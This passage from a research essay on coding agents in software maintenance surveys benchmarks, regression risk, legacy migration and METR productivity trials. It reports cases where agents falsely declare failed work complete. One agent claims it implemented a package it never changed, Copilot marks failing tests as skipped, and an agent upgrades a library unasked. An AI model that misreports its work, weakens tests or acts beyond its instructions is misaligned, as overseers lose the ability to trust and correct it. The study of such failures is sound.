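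The average pass rate was 91.3% on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, but on clean code the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the code checker that defined "clean" in the study. They had a commercial reason to hope for a better pass rate on clean code, so their finding of no improvement is more believable. But both scores were above 90%, which left little room for improvement.

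With clean code, the agent used anywhere from 47% fewer tokens on one task to 44% more on another. Clean code helped most with tasks that involved several parts of a program, where the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens. It made almost no difference when the work centred on one complicated function, because the cleanup had spread that function's logic over more places for the agent to read.

This kind of technical debt, then, seems to make an agent's work slightly more expensive rather than cause it to fail. On a task that costs $10 in tokens, clean code would save about 75 cents. A team would need many such tasks to pay for a large clean-up, unless the clean-up also helps the people who read the code. Each attempt in the study started from a fresh copy of the code, so the study can't show what happens when mess accumulates over years.

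### Why agents leave inherited faults alone

Agents tend to treat existing work as correct. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the original request and code that another agent had submitted as finished, although it failed some hidden tests. In the main set of tasks, the typical inherited code already passed 98.4% of the tests, so finishing it should have been easier than starting again.

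All five models scored lower when they inherited earlier changes than when they started the same tasks clean, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. GPT-6-Sol dropped from 65.6% to 33.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash from 68.9% to 15.4%. Depending on the model, between 59% and 88% of the failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the beginning. The agents always looked at the inherited changes but never discarded them and started over.

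In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the inherited work and ran the visible tests. They passed, and it submitted the work without changing any files. It wrote in its report, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The same model had passed all 11 failing tests when it started from a clean copy.

Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. Agents use the inherited work to decide what remains to be done instead of checking it against the request. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows something similar in features that agents built in two to ten stages. After a failed stage, agents did not notice the earlier error about 95% of the time, and their own tests rarely covered earlier stages.

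The longest tasks of this kind are in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026). It has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each step. In one task, an agent moves a web application from version 4.0 of the Rails framework to version 8.1. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of individual steps but completing every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. Thirty-eight of the tasks were not completed by any of the nine models, even with four attempts each.

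Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that came after a success, but only 14.1% of those that came after a failure. This gap doesn't show that each failure caused the next, because some tasks are harder throughout, and most steps repeat the tests for earlier work, so an old fault can automatically fail a new step. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the same steps starting from correct code, as SWE-Maintain did and as Zeng and colleagues plan to do.

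In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, it listed specific failures or missing features and stopped anyway. Lack of time was rarely the problem, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

### How small risks add up over 50 changes

Suppose each change by an agent has a 2% chance of breaking something that used to work. The chance that 50 changes in a row break nothing is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one regression is 64%.

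If the team's tests catch nine out of ten regressions and the agent fixes those before anyone merges the change, the risk per change falls to 0.2%. The chance of at least one lasting regression over 50 changes is then 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%.

| Chance of a regression per change | At least one in 50 changes, without the tests | At least one in 50 changes, with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 5% |
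| 2% | 64% | 10% |
| 5% | 92% | 22% |

The last row may be the most realistic for agents that can't run tests. In SWE-CI, a model that avoided regressions in a quarter of its tasks would have caused a regression in roughly 7% of rounds, assuming 20 rounds per task. A model that avoided them in half its tasks would have caused one in about 3% of rounds. The true rates are higher if many tasks took fewer rounds. However, a round can include several requirements, so it may be a bigger change than most.

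The calculation also assumes that regressions are independent, but failures tend to cluster. If the steps in Multi-step SWE were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 would complete a typical eight-step task about 1% of the time (0.568⁸), rather than the 18.5% it achieved. A real project is therefore more likely to get through 50 changes without a regression than the table suggests, but after one regression, more are likely to follow. Clustering doesn't change the average number of regressions, which at 2% per change is still one per 50 changes without the tests and one per 500 with them.

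### What repairs the problem and what it costs

The most obvious remedy is to keep the tests from every earlier task and run them after each change. Pan and colleagues recommend this but did not try it, since their agents never saw those tests. In their study, it could have recovered at most the roughly 14 points that agents lost on their own code.

Running every test in a large project can take a long time. *TDAD* (2026) describes a tool that gives the agent a list of existing tests its change could affect. The agent runs those tests and corrects any regression before it submits the change.

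People still have to write tests for each new feature and remove them when the requirements change. They also need to stop agents from weakening the tests. Copilot, for example, marked failing tests in db_to_sqlite to be skipped. Tests protect only the requirements that someone has written into them, so an agent would have to recover any others from the project's history.

Tests that an agent writes for itself are less reliable because they repeat any misunderstanding of the request. In Multi-step SWE, agents in successful runs were more likely to check their work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program. In one migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application answered two web requests. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the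 difference and undid it.

Such checks don't have to slow the work down. For the same model and step, successful and failed sessions lasted about equally long, and most failed sessions had plenty of time left. The main extra work is setting up something to compare with, which is harder for a new feature than for a migration.

When a team knows that an agent's work is faulty, discarding it may be better than asking another agent to finish it. In SWE-Residual, GLM-5.3-Flash took a little over half as many steps when it continued from inherited work as when it started again, but it succeeded less than a quarter as often, so starting again took less than half as many steps per success. The agents in that study did not know the inherited work had failed. If they had been told which tests were failing, continuing might have taken fewer steps per success than starting again.

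Asking agents for tidier code is a poor substitute for any of this. In SlopCodeBench, such instructions raised the cost of each stage by about 12% on average and did not reduce the number of failures.

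## Which maintenance tasks resist automation and why

Coding agents do best on maintenance tasks that meet four conditions:

1. An automatic check reliably shows whether the change works.
2. Someone has written down what the change should achieve.
3. The agent can get all the information it needs.
4. People can undo a mistake cheaply.

Migrations suit agents because they usually come close to meeting all four. The table gives rough ratings for eight common tasks in a typical case, so a company with unusually good tests or records could do better.

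| Task | Reliable check | Written statement | Information in reach | Cheap to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version bump | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test-framework migration | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bug with a reproduction | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Flaky test | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Live database change | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Production incident | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
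| Undocumented legacy system | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Decision to drop a feature | No | No | Partly | Partly |

A reproduction is a set of steps that reliably triggers a bug, so an agent can repeat them to see whether the bug is gone. In a test-framework migration like Airbnb's, the check is weaker because the agent is rewriting the tests that would normally catch its mistakes.

### Checks that agents can't rely on

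A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. For example, a bicycle hire shop's program might save a record of each hire in the background, and a test might wait one second before looking for the record.

```python
def test_hire_is_saved():
    hire_bike(7, "Ana")
    time.sleep(1)
    assert rider_of(7) == "Ana"
```

On a busy server, saving sometimes takes longer than a second, and the test fails about once in 20 runs. If an agent changes something irrelevant and then runs the test 20 times, the test has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing every time. The agent would need 59 runs to get that chance below 5%.

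Making the test wait five seconds would help it pass more often, but may be the wrong fix. If customers look up their hire straight away and find nothing, the fault is in the program, and a longer wait in the test would hide it.

A check can also appear to succeed without running any tests. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested Claude Code on projects whose written instructions contained an outdated test command. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it found no tests and ended with an error. But Claude Code had passed the output through a second program to shorten it, and that program reported success. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one such command ran no tests, and Claude Code never flagged this as an error.

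The damage was small because the agent nearly always ran real tests later and fixed the bug. The damage would be greater in a project with no other tests.

Even with working tests, agents often can't tell when they have finished. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that after first reaching a correct solution, agents spent 48 to 63% of their remaining steps on verification. Some then broke the solution. A reliable check would probably let them stop sooner.

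### Requirements that nobody has stated

People rarely say everything they want at the start. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reconstructed tasks from real work with coding agents, and 87.6% of those tasks included something the user mentioned only after the first message.

Adding a requirement after an agent has started editing can waste work. Daniel Vaughan's *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026) summarises a study by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues of 3,553 coding sessions. When a user added a requirement partway through, the agent removed or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of its own code over the next five edits, compared with 29.4 after similar edits with no new requirement. The true difference may be smaller, since the measure counts some moved or reformatted lines as deleted. A stricter comparison reduced the ratio between the two averages from 1.96 to 1.66, and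 a ratio of 1.66 could be due to chance.

The same researchers also tested withholding one constraint until the second round of work. Agents then rewrote about nine lines, and 92.9% of the final tests passed, compared with 95.0% when they knew the constraint from the start. Stating a requirement late therefore does fairly little harm, but never stating it is a bigger problem. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-RPG and the Requirement Clarification Bottleneck* (2026) describes a benchmark of 163 tasks in which agents failed most often because they had not worked out requirements missing from the issue.

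About 82% of the late requirements in the session study were preferences, and Vaughan concludes that users could almost always have stated them earlier. But a transcript can't show whether the user already had the preference or formed it while watching the program being built.

Agents fail many tasks even when all the requirements are written down in advance. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks. The models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when they also received reports of what was still failing. Part of the gain probably came from the extra turns agents had in the staged versions. Of the 147 requirements that came later, 85 depended on information the agent could not have had earlier.

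### Taking over someone else's project

A long written record is also a poor substitute for a clear statement. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real projects already under way. An agent received the client's latest request, the project files and all the earlier messages, 187 on average, and had 30 minutes to make the change. The agent succeeded if the result built, did what the client asked and respected earlier requirements that still applied.

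Six combinations of model and harness each tried 37 requests once, for a total of 222 attempts.

| What the agent received | Complete successes | Project builds | New request works | Earlier requirements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier messages | 11 (4.95%) | 59% | 6% | 51% |
| Only the relevant messages | 6 (2.70%) | 47% | 3% | 41% |
| A correct statement of the requirements | 18 (8.11%) | 96% | 9% | 91% |

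The results in the last row are less impressive than they look, because every project already built and met the earlier requirements before the agent started. An agent that changed nothing would have scored 100% on both checks. The correct statement may have helped agents avoid damage, but it rarely got them to deliver the new work. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents hold on to old assumptions or edit too narrowly.

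The tests may be part of the reason GPT-6 Astra completed only four of the 37 requests when it had the correct requirements. It completed 59% of the tasks in the study by Feng and colleagues when it had every requirement at the start. This large gap suggests that some takeover tests may depend on details missing from the supplied statement, as in the SWE-bench task that required the name `get_annotation`. The 37 requests also come from just seven projects, and 15 of them involve circuit boards, Word templates or security reports. The takeover study is therefore better evidence that takeovers are hard than of how often agents would fail at them in an ordinary software company.

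Wang and colleagues also asked the agents to write out the updated requirements for 312 requests that contained enough information to proceed. No agent got the full set exactly right for any request. One client wanted a battery connector moved to the back of a circuit board. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly listed the existing layout requirements, including eight mounting holes, then left them out of its updated version, although the client had not withdrawn them.

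### Finding the cause of a failure in a running system

Reading the code is often not enough to find out why a live service has failed, because the cause may be a full disk, a changed setting or a problem in another company's service. *ITBench-AA* (2026), which Artificial Analysis developed with IBM, tests how well models find such causes in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines.

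*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes the 59 incidents. For each one, the agent gets saved alerts, error records and a description of the system, and has to name what caused the failure. In one incident, seven alerts reported high error rates because someone had taken servers offline for maintenance. An agent that misses any root cause scores zero for the incident. If it finds them all, it still loses marks for blaming components that were working properly.

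Around the launch of Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 46.7%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. In the original *ITBench* of 2025, agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability problems, but that test used different scoring, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

These scores measure diagnosis from saved data. In a real incident, someone also has to collect the data, and may discover that nobody recorded the measurement that would explain the failure. Then they have to repair the system while customers wait. But an engineer with a live system can also try things, such as restarting one component to see whether the errors stop. An agent at this level could be useful for suggesting where to look first, if wrong suggestions are quick to rule out.

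### Legacy systems

A legacy system is an old program that an organisation still depends on, often written in an outdated language. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) worked on one used to manage shopping malls. It has been in use for over two decades, serves more than 200 client companies and is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, moved 12 of its features to C#, a newer language.

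Alves, who maintains the system, first listed 331 business rules and database operations that the new version had to preserve. The agent preserved 92% of those in simple features, 81% in medium ones and 47% in the two complex ones. The whole job took about an hour and cost $50.29.

Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions and six were faulty code. For example, when someone requests a purchase, the old program can email the managers who have to approve it and hold the request until they decide. The new version saved the request but never sent the email.

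Most of the missing rules were in files the agent could read. Alves and colleagues found that the agent handled rules well when they sat together in one well-organised place, but often missed those scattered through the code for buttons and forms, even in simple features. The agent had only one attempt and no feedback, so it might have recovered many of the rules if it had been given a list of what was missing.

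Agents can write much of such a list themselves. In *AgentModernize*, Ahmed and Galib (2026) had agents extract business rules from old code before writing the replacement. The agents found 92.3% of the rules on a reference list, and Ahmed and Galib conclude that writing the new code was harder.

Agents can also help rebuild missing tests. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) deals with programs in COBOL, which many large companies still run on mainframes. An ordinary search program looks for inputs that reach untested parts of the code, and agents help when the search gets stuck. The researchers can then compare how the old and new programs behave on those inputs.

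Comparing an old program with its replacement shows where they differ, but somebody still has to decide which one is right. Old systems often contain faults that people have come to rely on. Suppose a billing program has always rounded invoices down, although its specification called for ordinary rounding. A new version with the same fault would pass every comparison. Whether to keep the fault depends on whether customers' systems now expect those totals, and the code doesn't record that.

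It is hard to know how well these methods work on real COBOL because, as *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) explains, companies keep such code private and the programmers who wrote it are retiring. The researchers therefore use AI to generate COBOL programs and then degrade them to resemble old ones. The shopping-mall results come from a single system, whose maintainer was available to list the rules.

### Naur's argument about what programmers know

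In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that nobody can fully write down what programmers know about a program. He called this knowledge the program's theory. Someone who has it can explain how each part of the program relates to the real world and why the part is the way it is. They can also see how best to fit in a new demand by recognising how it resembles what the program already does. Naur believed that people recognise these similarities much as they recognise faces, without rules they could pass on.

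The main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a larger language, and received the code, extensive design notes and advice from the original group. Several times they ignored features that the notes discussed at length and instead proposed patches that would have spoiled the design. The original group saw the problems instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over without such advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

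Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if the code still runs. He called that understanding the program's theory and argued that recovering it from documents alone is "strictly impossible", so a new team should usually discard the code and solve the problem afresh. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) applies his argument to coding agents. On Naur's view, a model cannot learn the theory, so the programmer has to hold all of it.

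*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a design AI can recover from code. Two models each wrote documents describing 29 Python libraries, and an agent rebuilt every library from each model's documents without seeing the original code. With only a description of the library's purpose, the rebuilt versions passed an average of 33.7% of the hidden tests. Adding the recovered requirements and architecture raised this to 35.8%, which could easily be chance. The extra documents also brought the structure closer to the original, from 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

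So the documents conveyed part of the design that the tests didn't. The experiment can't show much more, because the agent used a small model and ran out of steps in 69% of its runs. It also doesn't test Naur's main claim, which is about whether newcomers can change a program well.

The evidence on that claim is mixed. Agents regularly fix bugs in projects whose authors they can't consult, and maintainers accept many of the fixes, so newcomers can make some sound changes from the code and documents alone. But agents also make the kind of change that Naur described. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 sent half of each warning through `LOG_WARNING` and printed the other half directly, which produced the correct output but was poor design.

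Naur's advice to start again may be more practical now that agents can write code so cheaply, but agents still need something to work from. In ProgramBench, which *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* also describes, agents had to recreate programs without the source code, by running them and reading their documentation. By mid-2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recreated only 3% of them closely enough to pass at least 95% of the tests. Bun's port to Rust went much better, but its agents had the old code, a large test suite and Bun's creator directing them.

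Naur's argument is strongest on the reasons behind code. A rule may be in a program because of a law, a promise to one customer or a mistake, and the code often looks the same in each case. Sas and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the original intentions from the code. A new human programmer has the same problem, but can at least find out who to ask.

### Changes that are hard to undo

If an agent makes a bad edit to a program, the team can restore the previous version within minutes, but that doesn't restore data the program has lost. For example, if a bicycle shop stops taking deposits and an agent deletes the deposit records from its database, restoring the old code won't bring those records back.

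```sql
ALTER TABLE bikes DROP COLUMN deposit;
```

The command works and every test passes. A month later, the accountant needs the old deposits. Restoring the old program brings back the code that reads the deposits, but not the amounts. Someone has to find the amounts in a backup and combine them with the records added since.

Adding bad data can cause similar trouble. In the shopping-mall migration, the old program updated a mobile device's record if one existed and created one if it didn't. The agent's version always created one, which produced duplicates. Correcting the code would stop new duplicates, but someone would still have to sort out the existing ones. Alves and colleagues kept the old database to avoid the extra problems of moving data, so their results don't cover data migration, one of the riskier parts of replacing an old system.

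Teams can make many of these changes safer without a better model, though the precautions take time. An agent could test the deletion on a copy of the database, or hide the column and delete it only after a few months without complaints.

### Which limits better models can move

Newer models are getting better at diagnosis, with scores on ITBench-AA rising about ten points in six months. Omissions like those in the shopping-mall migration may also become rarer, since the agent had access to most of the rules and models newer than Opus 4.6 are now available.

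A better model can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, but it might notice that the fact is missing and ask for it. Current models are poor at judging when to ask. Of the 312 requests in the takeover study that contained enough information, GPT-6 Sol correctly went ahead on only 148, while Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead on 256. A company can help by recording the reasons for its decisions and giving agents access to the records.

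Limits on authority are different because people choose them. AI Engineer's guide to coding agents distinguishes telling an agent what a program should do from deciding what the agent may do, and describes one that cannot merge its own pull request. The agent may well be able to judge the change, but the team wants someone else to approve it. A company might lift this restriction for documentation and keep it for payments. The company has to answer for a change that exposes customers' data whether a person or an agent wrote the code, so it has a reason to keep a person responsible for risky changes even when agents make fewer mistakes.

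Deciding whether to drop a feature is the clearest case of a maintenance task that resists automation. Pillow's developers gave fifteen months' notice before they removed `Image.ANTIALIAS`, and the removal broke programs that other people had written. An agent could have estimated how many projects used the name, drafted the notice and made the edit. But no test could have shown whether a tidier library was worth the extra work for its users, because that depended on what Pillow's developers owed them.

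## Do developers finish their work faster with agents?

Developers probably work faster with agents now, but the main trials don't give a reliable figure for how much. In a trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. A larger trial that began later that year pointed to a small time saving, but so many developers avoided working without AI that the researchers distrust the result.

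METR ran both trials, as well as the study of SWE-bench fixes with maintainers. Unlike benchmarks, the trials measure the time a person spends explaining the task, waiting, checking the result and correcting it. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save time if its failures are quick to spot.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on open-source projects to which they already contributed, such as scikit-learn. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

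Each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their working time, including time spent on any changes after review.

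Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average. Part of that gap was bad luck, because the coin had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. By the developers' own forecasts, these would have taken 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other group. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

```text
log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast without AI)
```

`AI` is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. For two equally hard tasks, e^b is the time with AI divided by the time without it. The estimate was 1.19, meaning tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

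The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They thought a task that takes 100 minutes without AI was taking them 80 minutes with it, when the average was 119. Outside experts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Practically all of this work was maintenance under the broad definition, because people were already using the projects. One task was to fix a function that split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into too many sentences. Developers labelled each task as a bug fix, new feature, exploration or refactor, but Becker and colleagues don't report how many tasks had each label. So the trial can't show whether AI slowed fixes more than features, or how many tasks resembled a library update.

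### Why experienced developers were slower

Developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI, even though they didn't have to use it. Most likely, they kept using it because they thought it was helping. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI code. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

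The developers also knew this code so well that AI had trouble making them faster. It slowed them more on kinds of task they had done many times before. Several said the model lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, as Naur would have predicted. One knew that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, but found this hard to explain to the model. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as tentative, because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves little data in each.

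Lack of practice is a weaker explanation than it first appeared. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported over 100 hours of experience, and including that person's tasks lowers the estimated speedup to roughly zero.

Earlier trials had found that AI saved time, but on very different work. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023), programmers wrote a small web server from scratch, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. They had no existing code to understand and no maintainer to satisfy, and the model had probably seen many similar servers in its training data.

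Migration falls somewhere between the two. A programmer moving the bicycle shop to SQLAlchemy 2 knows the shop's code but has to look up what changed in the library. In the 2025 trial, AI slowed developers less on tasks that required outside documentation. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change) thought AI had saved three hours. So the 19% slowdown is probably a better guide to small fixes by someone who knows exactly where to look than to migrations.

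### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were becoming common. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
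|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI saved no time. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is harder to explain by chance. A rough calculation from the two intervals, treating the trials as independent, gives about a 1 in 40 chance of a difference that large if nothing had changed. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may not be typical of the rest.

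The result for new recruits doesn't quite fit the explanation for the first trial's result. Some of their projects were smaller and newer, where AI should have helped more, but they appeared to save less time than the returning developers. The intervals for the two groups overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

### Who stayed out, and which tasks they held back

METR thinks the follow-up probably understates how much time AI saves because developers avoided the half of the trial that banned it. One developer described skipping tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

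Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without an agent, and the tenth takes two hours with an agent and 20 by hand. All ten would take 20 hours with an agent and 38 by hand, a saving of 47%. METR's regression works with percentage changes, which gives the long task less weight, so it would measure a saving of 21%. If the developer kept the tenth task out of the trial to avoid doing it by hand, the measured saving would fall to zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had held back some tasks for this reason.

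A trial also underestimates the time saved if the developers who benefit most refuse to take part. Suppose half of all developers save 50% of their time and the other half save nothing, so the average saving is 25%. If everyone in the first half refuses, the measured saving is zero. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing than before.

Some participants left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the completed tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is.

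This assumes that developers know where AI helps them, and the first trial showed that they can badly misjudge it. However, they were better at ranking tasks than at estimating the time saved. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. So METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but its size is unknown.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up data, gives some support to this. It estimates a time saving of 6% across all the tasks, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD, a pseudonymous blogger, picked the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no confidence intervals. Only tasks that take more than an hour can save a developer an hour, so the split partly separates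 long tasks from short ones. It doesn't separate fixes from features or migrations.

TFD also gives a rough estimate of how the missing data would change the result. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and they resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall time saving would be about 20%. The true saving could be higher, because the largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%, and the people who refused to take part may save more than anyone who stayed.

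Other biases could make the speedup look larger. A developer who has relied on agents for a year may have become slower without them, so agents would look more helpful than they would against that developer's old speed. Today's slower speed is the right baseline for a company deciding whether to keep its agents, but not for measuring how much faster software gets written than in 2022. Some developers may also avoid working by hand because it is unpleasant, whether or not it is slower; one compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

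### Several agents and one clock

Agents make tasks harder to time because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes writing instructions for a bug fix, works on another task for 50 minutes while the agent runs, then spends 20 minutes checking the result. The fix took 30 minutes of the developer's attention and 80 minutes by the clock. If it would have taken an hour by hand, using the agent halved the time the developer spent on it but increased the time until it was done by a third.

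METR's first trial counted only active time, which would be 30 minutes here. That method is harder to apply when a developer runs three or four agents at once. The developer may spend five minutes working out which agent needs attention, and that time doesn't belong to any one task. Each interruption also slows the developer's other work, so the lost time may be counted under a task that didn't use AI. A developer who instead logs the full 80 minutes for each of several overlapping tasks can record more hours than they worked.

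These errors can push the estimate up or down, and a larger sample wouldn't remove them. They also affect the heaviest users of agents most. Counting everything a developer finishes in a week would avoid the problem, but only if the researchers assigned developers to work without AI for whole weeks or for the whole study, which developers refuse to do.

### A newer model on a fixed task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. In this pilot, published on 30 November, METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

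Nobody in the pilot could hold back a task, since there was only one, and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot compares two models with each other, so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. It would therefore be wrong to combine the pilot's 1.8 with the 18% from the follow-up trial.

Making an existing script faster counts as perfective maintenance under the international standard, but it is an unusually convenient example. The goal is a single number, the script's running time, and every run shows whether the last change helped. A participant who gets halfway has still improved the script, whereas half a database migration may be worse than none. Running time also doesn't show whether a maintainer would want the change, which is uncertain because public projects often turned down agents' attempts to make programs faster.

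### What surveys, trials and records can establish

Surveys are much better at finding out what developers prefer than at measuring their speed. After the 2025 trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed the group down. They may have found the work less tiring, or valued something else that the trial didn't time. In a METR survey reported in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR warned that the true figure may be lower.

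A large speed-up can also add little value. Suppose an agent takes an hour to write a tidy-up script that would have taken ten hours by hand. The developer is ten times faster on that task, but if the script was never worth more than an hour's work, the gain in value is small. METR therefore distinguishes between the speed-up on tasks people already did, the speed-up on tasks they took up because of AI, and the change in value. The same problem affected the companies' migration figures, which counted upgrades that nobody would have done by hand.

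A randomized trial can show better than the other two methods that AI caused a change in completion time, but only for the particular people, tasks and tools studied. The 2025 trial is sound evidence about experienced contributors using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it is not evidence that today's agents slow anyone down. Using fixed tasks makes trials workable again, but also makes them less like a maintainer's ordinary work.

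Usage records cover far more work and don't depend on anyone's memory, but they measure activity rather than speed. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour the work was forecast to take. That difference could be due to chance, but if it was real, a company tracking only the amount of code written would have seen a large gain even though its developers were taking longer to finish their work.

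Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tries to estimate how much agents help developers from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If agents take two lines to do what people did in one, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done.

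METR has also examined 5,305 records of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time saved. The records show what the agent did, but someone still has to estimate how long a person would have taken without it, and whether anyone would have done the work at all.

Records are more useful when they include firms that started using AI at different times, because the late starters show what would probably have happened without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) made this comparison across 718 firms and found that coding became more productive but that only part of the gain reached finished software.

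## Why large gains in coding become small gains in output

Faster coding adds little to a company's output if the other steps in software production stay slow. Two economic studies from 2026 found this pattern. Among developers on GitHub, AI tools raised commits (saved changes) by about 180% but releases by only 30%. Across 718 firms, coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, while the rise in completed tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. The main obstacle in those firms was code review.

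### Amdahl's law

A developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings, as Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about computers in 1967, and the formula now carries his name. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

```text
speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
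```

Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week on maintenance, and agents can do 30 hours' worth of it ten times faster. The 30 hours shrink to three and the other 70 stay the same, so the team needs 73 hours and works 1.37 times as fast. Even if the agents took no time, the team would still need 70 hours, so it could work at most 1.43 times as fast.

Someone also has to check what the agents did. If checking takes nine hours, 30% of the time the work used to take, the total rises to 82 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.22. Doubling the agents' speed would then save only another 1.5 hours, while halving the checking time would save 4.5.

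Amdahl's law applies when a team keeps the same mix of work. But a team that can produce code with little effort can change the mix, for example by having agents write extra tests so that people check less by hand. How much this helps depends on how easily code can replace people's effort.

### Why unlimited code has a limited effect

In economics, a production function is a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. One common type has a constant elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With an elasticity of 0.25, if people's time became 10% more expensive relative to code, a firm minimizing its costs would raise its ratio of code to people's time by only about 2.5%.

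Here is the formula with equal weights on code and on the effort people put into reviewing, combining and releasing it.

```text
output = (½ × code^r + ½ × effort^r)^(1/r)
r = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity
```

Suppose code and effort both start at 1, so output is also 1. An elasticity of 0.25 makes r equal to −3. Agents then either double the code or supply an unlimited amount, while people's effort stays at 1.

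```text
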